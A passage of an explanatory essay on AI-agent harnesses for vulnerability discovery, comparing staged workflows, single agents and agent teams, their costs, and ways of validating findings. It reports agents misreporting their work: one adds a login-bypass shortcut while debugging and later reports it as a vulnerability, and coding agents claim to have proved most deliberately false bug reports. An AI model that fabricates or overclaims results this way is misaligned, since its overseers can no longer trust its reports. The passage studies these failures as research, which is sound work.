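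Other developers have reached similar conclusions. The payments company Block has released CodeCrucible, which gives a model as much of a project's code as will fit and lets it look for flaws. More often, a static analysis tool first selects suspicious code for the model to review. PentesterLab (2026) explains that with Block's approach, the model can find problems that no existing rule describes. *$ cat bugs.txt* (2026), from the security firm Calif, describes a search that began when someone gave an agent the source code of the FreeBSD kernel and asked it to find bugs. The search led to a way of gaining full control of a FreeBSD machine.

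A harness also takes work to maintain, and it can hold back newer models. Microsoft and Cloudflare value theirs because it outlasts any one model, but Carlini found that one he built in late 2024, for attacks on machine learning systems, became a handicap. He let the model edit only six files and run only three commands, because with more freedom it would have broken the machine. When he ran the harness again in March 2026, newer models tried to start long jobs in the background and read code while they waited, which was sensible but required more freedom than the harness allowed. Carlini thinks he could almost certainly find more flaws with a better harness, but he expects a new model to arrive before he finishes building it.

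These experiences can be reconciled, because a harness's instructions about how to look for a flaw seem to go out of date quickly, while its software for record-keeping and checking stays useful. Winfunc, for example, used the open models GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 to find six flaws in the web server NGINX. Its earlier versions gave the model detailed instructions for tracing data through a program and deciding whether an attacker could reach a flaw. PentesterLab reports that Winfunc is now removing these instructions because newer models can do much of this reasoning themselves. Winfunc is keeping the software that coordinates jobs, removes duplicates and validates findings.

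The work of maintaining a harness is also a weaker argument against building one than it was. Anthropic released an open-source harness for vulnerability discovery in June 2026. In binyu's discussion thread *Anthropic's open-source framework for AI-powered vulnerability discovery* (2026), the security researcher Thomas Ptacek compared harnesses to the jigs that woodworkers make for their own workshops. He advised looking at Anthropic's for ideas and then asking a model to write one that suits you. If a harness is that easy to make, a team has less reason to avoid building one or to hold on to it afterward.

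### Where the ability comes from

The broadest argument for minimal structure is that models have become better at finding flaws with little reliance on human theories of how to find them. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find flaws. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

One of their internal tests illustrates the change. They ran each model once at about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash it caused at each one on a five-step scale. Two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades. Mythos Preview produced 595 in those grades. It also reached the most serious grade, taking over the running program, on ten fully patched targets, which neither earlier model did on any target. Models have kept improving. Anthropic's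 *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* reported in October 2026 that an unreleased model had found critical flaws in widely used browsers and operating systems, including Chrome, Safari and Linux.

*Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (Thomas and Erin Ptacek, 2026) connects this trend to "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that over decades of AI research, methods that used more data and computing power had repeatedly outperformed methods built on human expertise. The Ptaceks think the same will happen in security, because models have already been trained on the public record of known types of flaw and an enormous amount of source code. Finding a vulnerability is largely a matter of matching those types of flaw to the code and working out whether an attacker can reach the flawed code. They expect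 a substantial share of important vulnerability research to consist of pointing an agent at some code and asking it to find flaws.

Their essay includes good objections from people they consulted. One, at a large software company, believes the best results will still go to those who can give agents program analysis tools and formal methods, which use mathematics to prove things about code. Cloudflare's experience suggests otherwise, at least for one tool, since its hunters ignored the static analysis software its engineers had connected. Another researcher pointed out that many techniques have never been written down, so a model can't have read about them. This is a reason to let experts add what they know, as Microsoft did with its plugin for Windows log files.

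Anthropic sells the model, so it has an interest in crediting it. Carlini acknowledges a related bias. Anthropic employs him partly to learn what its models can do, so he has more reason to study the model than to perfect the software around it. He also doesn't pay for his tokens. A company that pays for its own might spend a month on a harness that finds nearly as many flaws for a small fraction of the cost.

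### The structure that remains

Even Anthropic's harness has some structure. It ranks files, gives each agent a different starting point, runs many agents and has another agent check the results. The ranking is a very crude form of recon, and the rest closely matches the short list of stages that Cloudflare suggests to new teams. The results on OpenBSD and FFmpeg therefore show that a minimal workflow can be enough, but not what a single agent would have found if given the whole operating system and $20,000.

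The final check can catch false reports caused by the agent's own changes to the program. Carlini describes a common failure in which an agent adds a shortcut early on, such as one that lets it log in without permission while debugging. Hours later, after compressing its memory several times, the agent finds the shortcut and reports it as a vulnerability. The checking agent rejects the report because it works from a clean copy of the program, where the flaw doesn't exist. A single agent that judged its own work in the same session could easily miss the mistake.

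Most of the published flaws are also memory errors, which suit a simple harness unusually well. Carlini and colleagues chose them partly because a crash detector can confirm them, so the agent doesn't need other agents to debate whether a flaw is real. It is less clear how well the method works for flaws that don't cause a crash. The Ghost flaw is encouraging, but the comparison of methods for finding logic bugs is stronger evidence because it tested the simple methods against others. When Carlini searched web applications, though, he filed only a few of the most serious findings and reproduced each one himself because he still worried that the model might be wrong.

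The best account of where an open-ended agent needs help comes from Trail of Bits, the firm behind Buttercup, whose engineers like using one. The firm has been working with OpenAI to find and fix bugs in open-source software. Its *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a feature of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, that lets the agent work towards an objective by itself for as long as it needs. The engineers put a lot of effort into defining a successful result and tell the agent almost nothing about how to reach it.

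The engineers have some evidence that giving an agent few instructions works. Codex found nothing when they gave it the exact cause of a known bug and asked for similar ones, but it found many when they cut the description to a single sentence about the general type of bug. They reported nine, and the projects had fixed three by the time the firm published its account.

Coverage was more of a problem, because Codex tended to skip parts of a program even when the engineers asked it to read everything. They wrote a tool that records which lines it has read. On zlib, it kept returning to the same part of the code. When they asked for both bugs and good coverage, Codex concentrated on coverage and did worse at finding bugs. They eventually had Codex choose the five most promising areas, gave each its own session, and let a sixth session explore the rest freely. Cloudflare's engineers, who favour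 staged workflows, also ended up managing coverage from outside the agent.

Trail of Bits built a system to look for vulnerabilities in the compiler for the Rust programming language. It starts from serious bugs that the Rust project has fixed or recorded. A first check discards those with no bearing on security, and an orchestrator starts a separate agent for each of the rest. Each agent looks for a new flaw with the same underlying cause and decides how to search for it. Two judges that use different models must both accept a candidate before a person checks that nobody has already reported it. Every Rust bug that the firm submitted came from this system. It is a staged workflow with open-ended agents in the middle, and its builders most value the freedom those agents have.

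Anthropic's service for open-source projects seems to put more software around the model than the April harness did. The maintainer of radare2, a reverse-engineering tool, received 372 reports from the service in late October. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) found no false positives among them and gives the service's private harness much of the credit, especially for how it builds the program with a crash detector, produces inputs that trigger each flaw and verifies the results.

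### Long runs that failed

Some of the least structured searches have also been expensive failures. One of the worst requests that Trail of Bits saw in its project only asked Codex to find bugs in a named program. Codex could not tell when it had finished, so it kept running and reported bugs that made no practical difference. Even a minimal request has to define success, which Anthropic's does partly by asking for one flaw and a demonstration of it.

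Eddie Zhang ran a more careful test on phpIPAM, a network address manager with a flaw that was not yet public. PentesterLab reports that an autonomous run of the security agent Strix missed the flaw after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens. Some of the strongest commercial models found it only some of the time. A model running on Zhang's own hardware found it every time when a simple harness took it through the code one file at a time. That review used 120 million tokens, twice as many as the Strix run, but it was affordable because running a local model costs little more than the electricity.

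This was one flaw in one program, and it is weak evidence about Strix in general. Almost every model spotted the flaw once the review reached the right file, so the search probably failed more because of where the agent looked than because of how well it could reason. The successful harness, like Anthropic's, did little more than make sure the model visited different files.

Joseph Thacker and a colleague known as JD struggled longer with an agent that looks for flaws in live websites. Their first version filled a dashboard with vulnerabilities, but most turned out not to be real. The agent would run a few tests, accept the first plausible explanation and move on. Adding more instructions didn't help, which fits the case for keeping them short, but neither did leaving the agent alone. They had to record everything it did, force it to keep investigating weak signs, and add an orchestrator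 to decide which targets deserved more time. At one point the agent was using 80% of its tokens trying to log in, so they set aside a computer to keep its sessions open. After five months, the system had reported 126 flaws.

A single agent did even worse at a related job. *CVE-Factory* (2026) tested Claude Code on 31 known vulnerabilities. For each one, the agent had to set up the affected software and reproduce the flaw, and it completed none of the tasks. Some of this software needs several connected services to run, so the result is better evidence about long, fiddly setup work than about discovering flaws. The paper's own system divides the job among several agents but gives them more freedom than an earlier system with a relatively fixed pipeline. It did better than both Claude Code and that earlier system.

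A last reason for caution is that a staged workflow also found the OpenBSD flaw. Niels Provos, who had added the faulty code to OpenBSD in November 1998, described on the APNIC blog how he repeated the discovery. His workflow began with Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, so the find didn't strictly require either Anthropic's best model or its minimal design. But Provos already knew which code to point the workflow at, whereas Anthropic had paid for a thousand runs partly because it didn't know where to look.

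## Which design finds more for the same cost

The two searches that found the OpenBSD flaw started with different information about where to look, so comparing them can't show which design finds more for the same cost. A fair test would give each design the same model, programs and budget. No company with a large pipeline has published such a test. Academic researchers have come closer, mostly on smaller problems.

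Some argue for fixed stages and others for open-ended agents. A third view is that no design is best in general, and that a team should choose one to suit the task. David and Gervais, of University College London, reached this conclusion in April 2026 after the most direct comparison of designs for security work so far.

### Six hundred runs on twenty small programs

David and Gervais wrote 20 small programs, ten web services in Python and ten network services in C, each with one deliberate flaw of a different type. They tested five agent designs with three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2. The agents could always send requests to the running program. In half the runs they could also read its source code (whitebox testing), and in the other half they could not (blackbox testing). Each combination of design, model, program and access ran once, for a total of 600 runs.

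Every design used the same tools and the same basic prompts. A run counted as a validated detection only if the system named the right type of flaw and its attack worked, as confirmed by an automatic check that used no language model.

The designs differ mainly in how many suspicions they test:

- The single agent writes a ranked list of suspected flaws and tests them in order until one test succeeds.
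- Three independent agents each do the same job without communicating, and the harness keeps the best result.
- In peer voting, three agents examine the program and each votes for the flaw it thinks most likely. The system tests the winner and, if that fails, the runner-up.
- The central planner ranks its suspicions and passes only the first to a specialist agent, which tries to prove it. If the specialist succeeds, a validator checks the result again.
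- The hybrid tests the planner's first choice and one alternative from a second group of agents, then keeps the stronger result.

The table gives the results of David and Gervais, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The cost per run is the cost per validated finding multiplied by the overall success rate.

| Design | Source visible | Source hidden | Overall | Cost per validated finding | Cost per run |
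|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 68.3% (50.0–85.0) | 33.3% (16.7–51.7) | 50.8% | $0.058 | $0.029 |
| Three independent agents | 75.0% (56.7–90.0) | 53.3% (33.3–73.3) | 64.2% | $0.143 | $0.092 |
| Peer voting | 66.7% (46.7–85.0) | 25.0% (10.0–41.7) | 45.8% | $0.212 | $0.097 |
| Central planner | 53.3% (33.3–73.3) | 20.0% (8.3–35.0) | 36.7% | $0.115 | $0.042 |
| Hybrid | 71.7% (53.3–88.3) | 31.7% (15.0–48.3) | 51.7% | $0.155 | $0.080 |

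The intervals are wide and mostly overlap because there were only 20 programs. Comparing two designs program by program is more informative. In that comparison, three independent agents beat the single agent by 20.0 percentage points when the source was hidden, with an interval of 8.3 to 33.3. When the source was visible, the lead was 6.7 points, with an interval of 0 to 15.0, so there may be no real difference in that case.

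Access to source code and the type of target affected success more than the design did. Across all five designs, the agents succeeded in 67.0% of runs when they could read the source code and 32.7% when they could not. They succeeded in 74.3% of runs on the web services but only 25.3% on the C programs. By comparison, the success rates of the best and worst designs were 27.5 points apart. The three models had similar success rates, between 47.5% and 52.0%, but a validated finding cost $0.047 with Kimi K2 and $0.258 with GPT-5.2. Cost per finding varied more between models than between designs.

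### The price of the extra findings

The single agent succeeded in 61 of its 120 runs, at a total cost of about $3.54. The three independent agents succeeded in 77 of theirs, at a total cost of about $11.01. The 16 additional findings therefore cost about $0.47 each, eight times the average price of the single agent's findings.

Whether running three agents on one program is worth the money depends partly on how many programs a team has to check. A team with only one has nowhere else to spend the money. A team with many could spend roughly the same amount running one agent on each of three programs and expect about 1.5 validated findings, compared with 0.64 from running all three on the same program.

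The three agents together succeeded 64.2% of the time. If their attempts were independent and each had a 50.8% chance of success, all three would fail about 12% of the time, so at least one would succeed about 88% of the time.

But some tests were harder than others. The 20 programs, each tested with and without source code, make 40 combinations. Every run of every design succeeded in 11 of these and failed in another 11, so extra attempts make no difference there. The other 18 combinations account for 54 of each design's runs. The single agent succeeded in 28 of those. At that rate, at least one of three independent attempts should succeed in about 48 of the 54, and the three agents succeeded in 44. Differences in difficulty therefore explain most of the shortfall. The rest probably comes from smaller differences in difficulty among the 18 combinations and from copies of one model tending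 to fail in the same way.

In some of the hopeless cases, the agents had already found the flaw. Every run that could read the source of one C program correctly named its buffer overflow, but none could prove it. The same happened with a program that used memory after releasing it. In all, 49 runs named the right type of flaw without proving it, all on C programs with visible source. More agents of the same kind would be unlikely to help in these cases, but a better tool for demonstrating memory errors might.

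### Why the central planner came last

The central planner could choose only one suspicion, so a run could fail even when the second suspicion on its list was right. The validator could recheck the chosen suspicion but could not switch to another. The single agent, which had no planner, moved down its own list.

This comparison therefore measures the value of testing a second guess more than the value of planning. The other results roughly fit this. Peer voting and the hybrid could each test two guesses, and both did better than the planner. The single agent could test its whole list and did about as well as the hybrid for much less money. Three agents with three lists did best.

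This result can't be used to judge pipelines like Microsoft's and Cloudflare's, which follow up large numbers of candidates instead of committing a search to one. The programs were also only 15 to 44 lines long. An agent could read one in full, so it didn't need a map, a summary or a record of what other agents had covered, which are the main things a staged workflow provides. Each program had only one flaw, so the system could stop at its first success. David and Gervais ran 60 more tests on two programs of more than 10,000 lines, but they consider two programs too few to change their main conclusions. Newer models have since replaced all three that they used.

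The study is better evidence about how to handle a single small task within a large search than about how to organise the whole search. For small tasks, its results support using a simple agent and, where the extra findings are worth the price, making several separate attempts.

### Forty-five agents on fifteen projects

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment that compared two ways of searching 15 real software projects for flaws, both using Mythos Preview. A swarm of 45 coordinating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. Independent agents assigned to parts of the same projects found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or about 310,000 per flaw.

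The swarm's advantage shrinks if only flaws in each project's core directories count. The independent agents were told to search those directories. The swarm could search wherever it expected to find flaws most easily, and about half of its findings came from outside them. It used about 200,000 tokens for each flaw it found in the core directories, which Anthropic considers comparable with the independent agents' rate. That figure includes the tokens the swarm spent elsewhere, so it doesn't show which group would have used fewer tokens per flaw if both had searched only the core directories.

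The much larger swarm found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, or 57%, and missed the other nine. If it found the same share of all the flaws in the core directories, it missed about 100. That estimate is rough and probably too low, because both groups were more likely to find the easy flaws.

There are a few reasons to be cautious about the totals. The figure of 266 depends on the arbiter agent's judgement. Anthropic's chart also counts "tokens sampled", which normally means the tokens a model writes. If so, it leaves out the tokens the agents read, and 45 agents sharing a forum read a lot. The swarm's results also depended heavily on the model. It found 41 flaws with Opus 4.8 in place of Mythos Preview.

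Agents in the swarm built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of search. Anthropic predicts that this kind of coordination will eventually beat large numbers of agents working separately. That may well happen, but the results from the core directories are too close to show it.

Neither group was a full staged workflow, but one group's agents were each assigned a place to search, as in a staged workflow. The experiment is most useful for showing the effect of those assignments. Agents that chose where to search found more flaws per token, while agents with assignments stayed in the code that Anthropic had asked them to examine. A company that needs assurance about its login system would learn little about it from 50 flaws in a folder of old examples.

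### Comparisons from outside security

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on other kinds of tasks. It tested five designs much like those of David and Gervais on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of design, model and benchmark. Using several agents lowered performance by 0.3% on average, but the results varied widely. A team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where different agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. Independent agents did 70.0% worse than a single agent at planning how to make objects in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. Every kind of team did between 2% and 15% worse than the single agent at repairing bugs in real software.

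Independent agents had the lowest average of the five designs, succeeding 37.0% of the time against 46.6% for the single agent. David and Gervais found the opposite, probably because the two studies combined the agents' work differently. Kim, Gu and colleagues joined the answers together without checking them, so any agent's mistake ended up in the result. David and Gervais required each agent to prove the flaw it found by attacking the program, so one success was enough even if the other agents failed. Repeated attempts are a good use of money when software can recognise a right answer, as a crash detector does for memory errors, but less so for logic bugs, where someone or something has to judge each claim.

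Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could do a task more than about 45% of the time. The security results partly fit this pattern. Adding two agents helped little when the source code was visible and the single agent was well above that level, but helped a lot when the code was hidden and the single agent was below it. However, peer voting and the central planner both did worse than the single agent when the code was hidden, so a team does not always help on a hard task.

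One theoretical argument favours a single agent. When one agent summarises what it has read for another, the summary can lose information but can't add any. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) expresses this with a standard result from information theory, I(Y;M) ≤ I(Y;C). Here Y is the correct answer, C is everything the first agent has read, M is its message, and I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A single agent that has all the material and uses it well should therefore do at least as well as a team that works from messages.

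The test used questions that require combining several facts, and gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% across the models and question sets, agents working in sequence averaged 37.9%, and agents that debated averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the debating agents nearly matched the single agent, at 42.0% to 42.6%. One of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, mentioned about twice as many people, places and other names when it worked as a sequence of agents. This sometimes led to an answer the single agent had missed, but sometimes the agents strayed from the question.

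The theory depends on the single agent having all the material and using it well, and neither happens in a search of a large codebase. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the text that the models had to read with random words, the sequence of agents did better than the single agent. This is a crude imitation of a full context window, and their agents had no tools, but the result fits Cloudflare's experience of long sessions in which the agent lost track of its own findings.

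A workflow can also keep its stages without using separate agents. Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, took workflows designed for several agents and had one agent play each role in turn, within a single conversation. On most of their benchmarks, the single agent did about as well as the separate agents and cost less, because the computer running the model can reuse its processing of the earlier conversation. Scores sometimes dropped slightly. One workflow's score on a question-answering test fell from 72.1 to 68.4 when a single agent ran it, while the estimated cost fell from $1.44 to $0.53.

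The tasks were short, and the main tests used GPT-4o mini, an old and small model. In a long search for vulnerabilities, a single conversation would eventually fill the model's context window. A validator in that conversation would also have read all the reasoning it was supposed to check. One model playing every role can't provide the second opinion that Microsoft gets from using different models. Still, the result suggests that some of the benefit credited to separate agents may come from a good sequence of steps.

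### What counts as the same cost

These studies differ in what they hold equal. David and Gervais gave every design the same limits, but the three independent agents spent about three times as much as the single agent. Tran and Kiela counted only the tokens used for thinking. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) criticises Kim, Gu and colleagues for matching budgets only on average, and sets a firm limit on the tokens a team can write. The single agent has no such limit in the main comparison, only in a repeat of its runs.

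In that study's pilot, a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. The limit covers only written tokens because a limit on all tokens would have mostly penalised teams for reading the same instructions several times. But customers pay for reading too, so a team could do well on this measure and still cost more.

A dollar limit favours cheap models. *CyberGym-E2E* allowed $10 and 90 minutes for each attempt to find, prove and patch a flaw. More than half of Claude Opus 4.5's runs reached the spending limit and stopped early, which lowered its score. For a company deciding what to buy, dollars per validated finding is probably still the most useful measure, as long as it includes the cost of failed runs and the time people spend checking findings.

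### Newer tests on real software

In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in three harnesses on ten tasks from the CyberGym benchmark. For each task, the agent got a real C or C++ project and the place where test input enters it, but not the usual description of the flaw, and had to make the program crash. The model solved all ten tasks in OpenCode for $8.58, five in EnIGMA for $21.06, and five in Cybench for $49.34. The cost per solved task ranged from $0.86 in OpenCode to $9.87 in Cybench.

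All three harnesses run a single agent that chooses its own steps, so the comparison covers tools and memory but doesn't show whether stages help. Lu, Chen and colleagues suspect that memory was part of the problem. EnIGMA and Cybench discard the older part of a long session, and an agent may then have to repeat work.

They also added four published aids to each harness. One compresses the agent's history, another suggests flaws to investigate, a third reports which code a test reached, and the fourth maps which functions call each other. Each aid raised OpenCode's cost by 18% to 31%, and none could improve its score, which was already perfect. With the reports on which code a test reached, Codex running GPT-5.5 solved ten tasks instead of eight, and its cost fell from $21.43 to $17.00. With the same aid, EnIGMA solved three tasks instead of five and cost more. Because there were only ten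 tasks, each run once, some of these changes could be luck, but they give little support to the idea that extra structure is generally worth the money.

The agents used 43.1% of their tokens to find and understand code, and another 17.3% to work out what the flaw was and how to trigger it. Lu, Chen and colleagues therefore built AVRI, an aid that keeps a lasting record of how input moves through the program and what would make a particular operation unsafe, but leaves the agent free to choose its steps. In a separate test on 20 tasks, AVRI cut costs by 18.0% for Codex and 23.7% for OpenCode without reducing the number of tasks they solved. Cloudflare found something similar on a much larger scale when it moved its findings into a database outside the model.

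Another way to spend more is to let the same agent keep going. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) mathematically compares this with splitting the budget among a team of agents. In its model, a single agent's performance grows in proportion to its budget raised to a power β. When β is low, extra money soon stops helping. The way a team is organised has a similar exponent, s, and the team does better than the single agent only when s is greater than β. Limited context windows, garbled messages and agents that make the same mistakes all make it harder for a team to outperform a single agent.

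Nobody has measured s for vulnerability research, but there is now some evidence about how quickly single agents run out of findings. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had seven models search 12 parts of the Windows kernel without source code. The agents chose all their own steps and could write 3 million tokens for each part. Across the 12 parts, GPT-6 Sol found 51 flaws in the first million tokens on each part, 22 in the second and 43 in the third. Grok 4.7 found 18, then 6, then 1. The third million tokens was clearly worth buying for Sol but nearly wasted for Grok. The test doesn't show whether spending that money on a fresh Grok agent would have found more flaws.

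A bigger budget may also do little to help an agent find flaws it doesn't recognise. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tested agents on flaws in the business logic of real applications, at first with a limit of 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. With higher limits, agents succeeded in 8 of 139 attempts, and five of those successes needed no more time or money than the original limits allowed.

The Windows test also complicates the argument for tracking coverage. The number of functions an agent read had almost no correlation with the number of flaws it found (−0.04). For 77 of 110 previously unknown flaws, another model had read the faulty function by the same point in its budget but never reported a flaw there. On phpIPAM, by contrast, almost every model found the flaw once it reached the right file. A harness that sends agents to every part of a program solves the phpIPAM problem, but agents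 may still miss difficult kernel flaws in the code they read.

Good tools improved results more reliably. Sol found 67% fewer flaws when Kim, Lee and colleagues took away its disassembler, which turns machine code into something easier to read. Bajaj and colleagues accidentally ran a similar test on an Apple driver when their disassembler wasn't running, but their agent switched to a simpler tool and still found problems.

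### Choosing a design for the task

Kim, Gu and colleagues built a statistical model to predict which of their five designs would work best. It picked the best design in 87% of cases that were not used to build it, compared with 20% for a random choice. It was much worse at predicting how well a system would perform, explaining only 37% of the variation. Most of the patterns they found weakened under stricter statistical tests. The most reliable pattern was that teams of agents help less when a single agent already does well.

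A team searching real software can't tell how well a single agent is doing, because nobody knows how many flaws the program contains. David and Gervais suggest using what the team can observe instead, such as whether the source is available, how many places accept outside input and whether the agent's first tools fail. They propose a controller, not yet built, that would use these observations to estimate each design's chance of success, subtract a penalty for cost and choose the design with the highest score.

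The results suggest that choosing the number of agents based on whether the source is visible could save money. If the two additional agents cost the same in both cases, each extra validated finding costs about $0.31 when the source is hidden and $0.93 when it is visible. A team willing to pay up to $0.50 per extra finding would use three agents when the source is hidden and one when it is visible.

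A simpler approach is to start with one agent and add another only if the first fails. On David and Gervais's programs, this should find as many flaws as three agents working at once, for about $0.06 per program instead of $0.092, although failed runs may cost more than average. It would take longer, and it depends on knowing when to stop. That is clear in those programs because each has a single flaw, but a real program may have many more flaws after the first is proven.

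The task also determines which alternative a design has to outperform. Bajaj and colleagues say that agents work best in a structured workflow of several steps, but they compare this with asking a model to find flaws in one go. An open-ended agent that can run tests and revise its conclusions is a much stronger alternative. Their search of Apple's XNU kernel combined a structured workflow with open-ended investigation. They paired each part of the kernel with each type of flaw, gave an agent one pair at a time, and tested the flaws it suspected on a version of the kernel with a built-in crash detector.

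## How a system checks its findings and rejects false ones

A crash detector could show which of the suspected flaws in Apple's kernel were real. Many candidate findings have no such test, so an agent has to judge them, and builders disagree about whether the agent that found a flaw can also be its judge. Cloudflare forbids this because its engineers expect an agent that checks its own findings to approve them all. Anthropic is less strict, and its account of a search of the Firefox browser reports that Claude works best when it can check its own work with a trusted tool, such as one that shows whether an input really triggers a bug. Self-checking is less reliable when no such tool exists, or when the agent can get the tool to confirm a false finding.

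*AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that capable agents can be very poor at rejecting false bug reports. It tested Claude Code and Codex on 192 reports about large programs such as Firefox and SQLite, half of them false. For each report, the agent had to write a working proof of concept or state that it couldn't. Claude Code claimed to have proved 96% of the false reports, and Codex 85%. The agents hadn't written the reports, so bias toward their own findings doesn't explain the errors. The paper attributes them to models being rewarded for output that looks successful. If so, having a second agent check the findings isn't enough, and the evidence that agent has to produce also matters.

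### Second opinions from a model

The weakest check is having the same model reread its report. A second reading can catch a slip, such as a length check that the agent overlooked, but the model may well repeat a misunderstanding that led to the claim. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which models acting as judges preferred their own output. Starting a new session helps because the model no longer sees the reasoning that produced the finding.

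A separate agent told to disprove a reported bug is a stronger check than one told to confirm it. An agent asked to confirm the bug can repeat the report's argument, while one asked to disprove it has to look for whatever might block the attack, such as an earlier check on the input. Nie and colleagues describe one such system, GPTLens, in which one agent proposes weaknesses and a critic agent removes false positives. However, a critic may dismiss a real flaw for a weak reason.

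Agents that argue both sides, as in Microsoft's MDASH, should reduce that risk because one of them has to make the best case for the flaw. But a group can also reach the wrong conclusion through discussion. In one Anthropic experiment, groups of four agents had to choose between two options in situations such as hiring. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the right choice depended on facts that were each known to only one agent. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. A debate about code could go wrong in the same way if only one agent has opened the file that contains the decisive check.

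Using a different model as the judge should help most with misunderstandings. Cloudflare calls the different model in its second system an "unbiased" third party, which is probably too strong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of model that grade work against set criteria were wrong in the same places, even when they came from different vendors. Neither study tested judgements about vulnerabilities, but their results suggest that two models may agree on a finding because both made the same mistake.

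### How shared mistakes change the numbers

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 candidate findings, of which 100 are real, and a validator keeps 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. The validator passes 90 real findings and 45 false findings, which raises precision from 10% to 67% (90 of 135). Recall is 90%, not counting flaws the agent never found.

In general, if a share b of the candidates is real, and the validator keeps a share r of the real ones and a share f of the false ones, then

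precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

Precision depends heavily on b, the share of candidates that are real. If only 10 of the 1,000 candidates were real, the same validator would pass 9 real flaws and about 50 false ones, and precision would be 15%. A team could easily face a share this low in code that experts have already searched well.

The 5% figure also assumes that the validator is no more likely to accept the finder's mistakes than anyone else's. If 300 of the 900 false candidates in the earlier example come from misunderstandings that the finder and validator share, and the validator accepts 60% of those, it passes 180 of them, plus 30 (5%) of the other 600. It still passes 90 of the 100 real flaws, so recall stays at 90%, but precision falls to 30% because only 90 of the 300 candidates it accepts are real.

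In the first version of the example, adding a second validator with the same error rates and fully independent judgement would leave 81 real flaws and about 2 false ones. Precision would rise to 97% and recall would fall to 81%. A second validator that repeated every verdict of the first would change neither figure and would double the validation work.

Anthropic's experiments suggest that copies of one model behave much more alike than people do. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to make something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program. Anthropic warns that if one agent makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too. These agents were making open-ended choices, not judging bugs, and a validator with its own instructions won't copy the finder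 exactly. But the independent case above is too optimistic for two copies of one model.

A company may not notice from its own records that its validators are making the same mistakes as its hunters. Cloudflare's first round of validation used to reject 40% of candidates and now rejects 11%. Cloudflare attributes the drop to better information from its recon stage, which may be right. But its validators use the same model as the hunters, and they would also reject fewer candidates if they shared more of the hunters' mistakes. The only way to tell these explanations apart is to check a sample of candidates against something other than a model's opinion.

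### Checking the claim against the code

Ordinary software can easily catch some mistakes. Cloudflare's system checks that cited files exist and that the proposed patch and test are valid code, which removes findings about invented files and takes very little compute. Because this check doesn't use a model, it isn't subject to a model's misunderstandings, but it can't determine whether a claim about a real file is true.

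RepoAudit, which Nie and colleagues include in their review, follows data through a project and checks the conditions along each suspected path to rule out paths that the program could never take. Its precision was 78.4%, and it cost about $2.54 per project.

The strongest check is a test that triggers the flaw in unmodified code. Zhao and colleagues built AnyPoC around this idea, with three agents that work in turn. The first checks the report's facts against the code. It rejected one report of an alleged violation of the Rust programming language's rules after finding that the rules had changed. The second agent writes a proof of concept and runs it.

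The third agent, the checker, can't see the second one's reasoning. It first decides what would count as evidence of the bug, such as a particular error message. It then reruns the proof in a fresh workspace and judges the bug only by the result. It also rejects proofs that depend on an unrealistic setup.

The table compares the plain coding agents with AnyPoC, using the same models, on 96 true and 96 false reports. True reports counted in neither middle column received an invalid proof.

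| System | False reports rejected | True reports with a valid proof | True reports rejected | Average cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4 | 43 | 2 | $2.42 |
| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 82 | 62 | 28 | $5.02 |
| Codex | 14 | 47 | 9 | $1.26 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 92 | 61 | 33 | $2.61 |

AnyPoC costs about twice as much as a single run of Claude Code, so Zhao and colleagues also ran Claude Code twice on every report. The two runs produced 366 supposed proofs for people to check and included a valid proof for 56 of the true reports. AnyPoC produced 82 proofs, of which 62 were valid.

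The comparison is slightly unfair to the plain agents, because AnyPoC had already rejected half of the false reports in earlier use. The other 48 came from people who had reported bugs to the projects, and AnyPoC rejected 40 of these with Claude Code and 47 with Codex. The large improvement therefore doesn't depend on how the researchers chose the reports.

Reading the code caught more false reports than its low place in this order of checks would suggest. Of the false reports rejected, the first agent caught 72% on average, the second 21% and the checker 7%. It makes sense to start with a check that uses few resources, because *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents spent 73.8% of their budget on verification. It also found that false leads used up this effort and reduced the number of real flaws that agents discovered, so a false lead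 does damage even if the system eventually rejects it.

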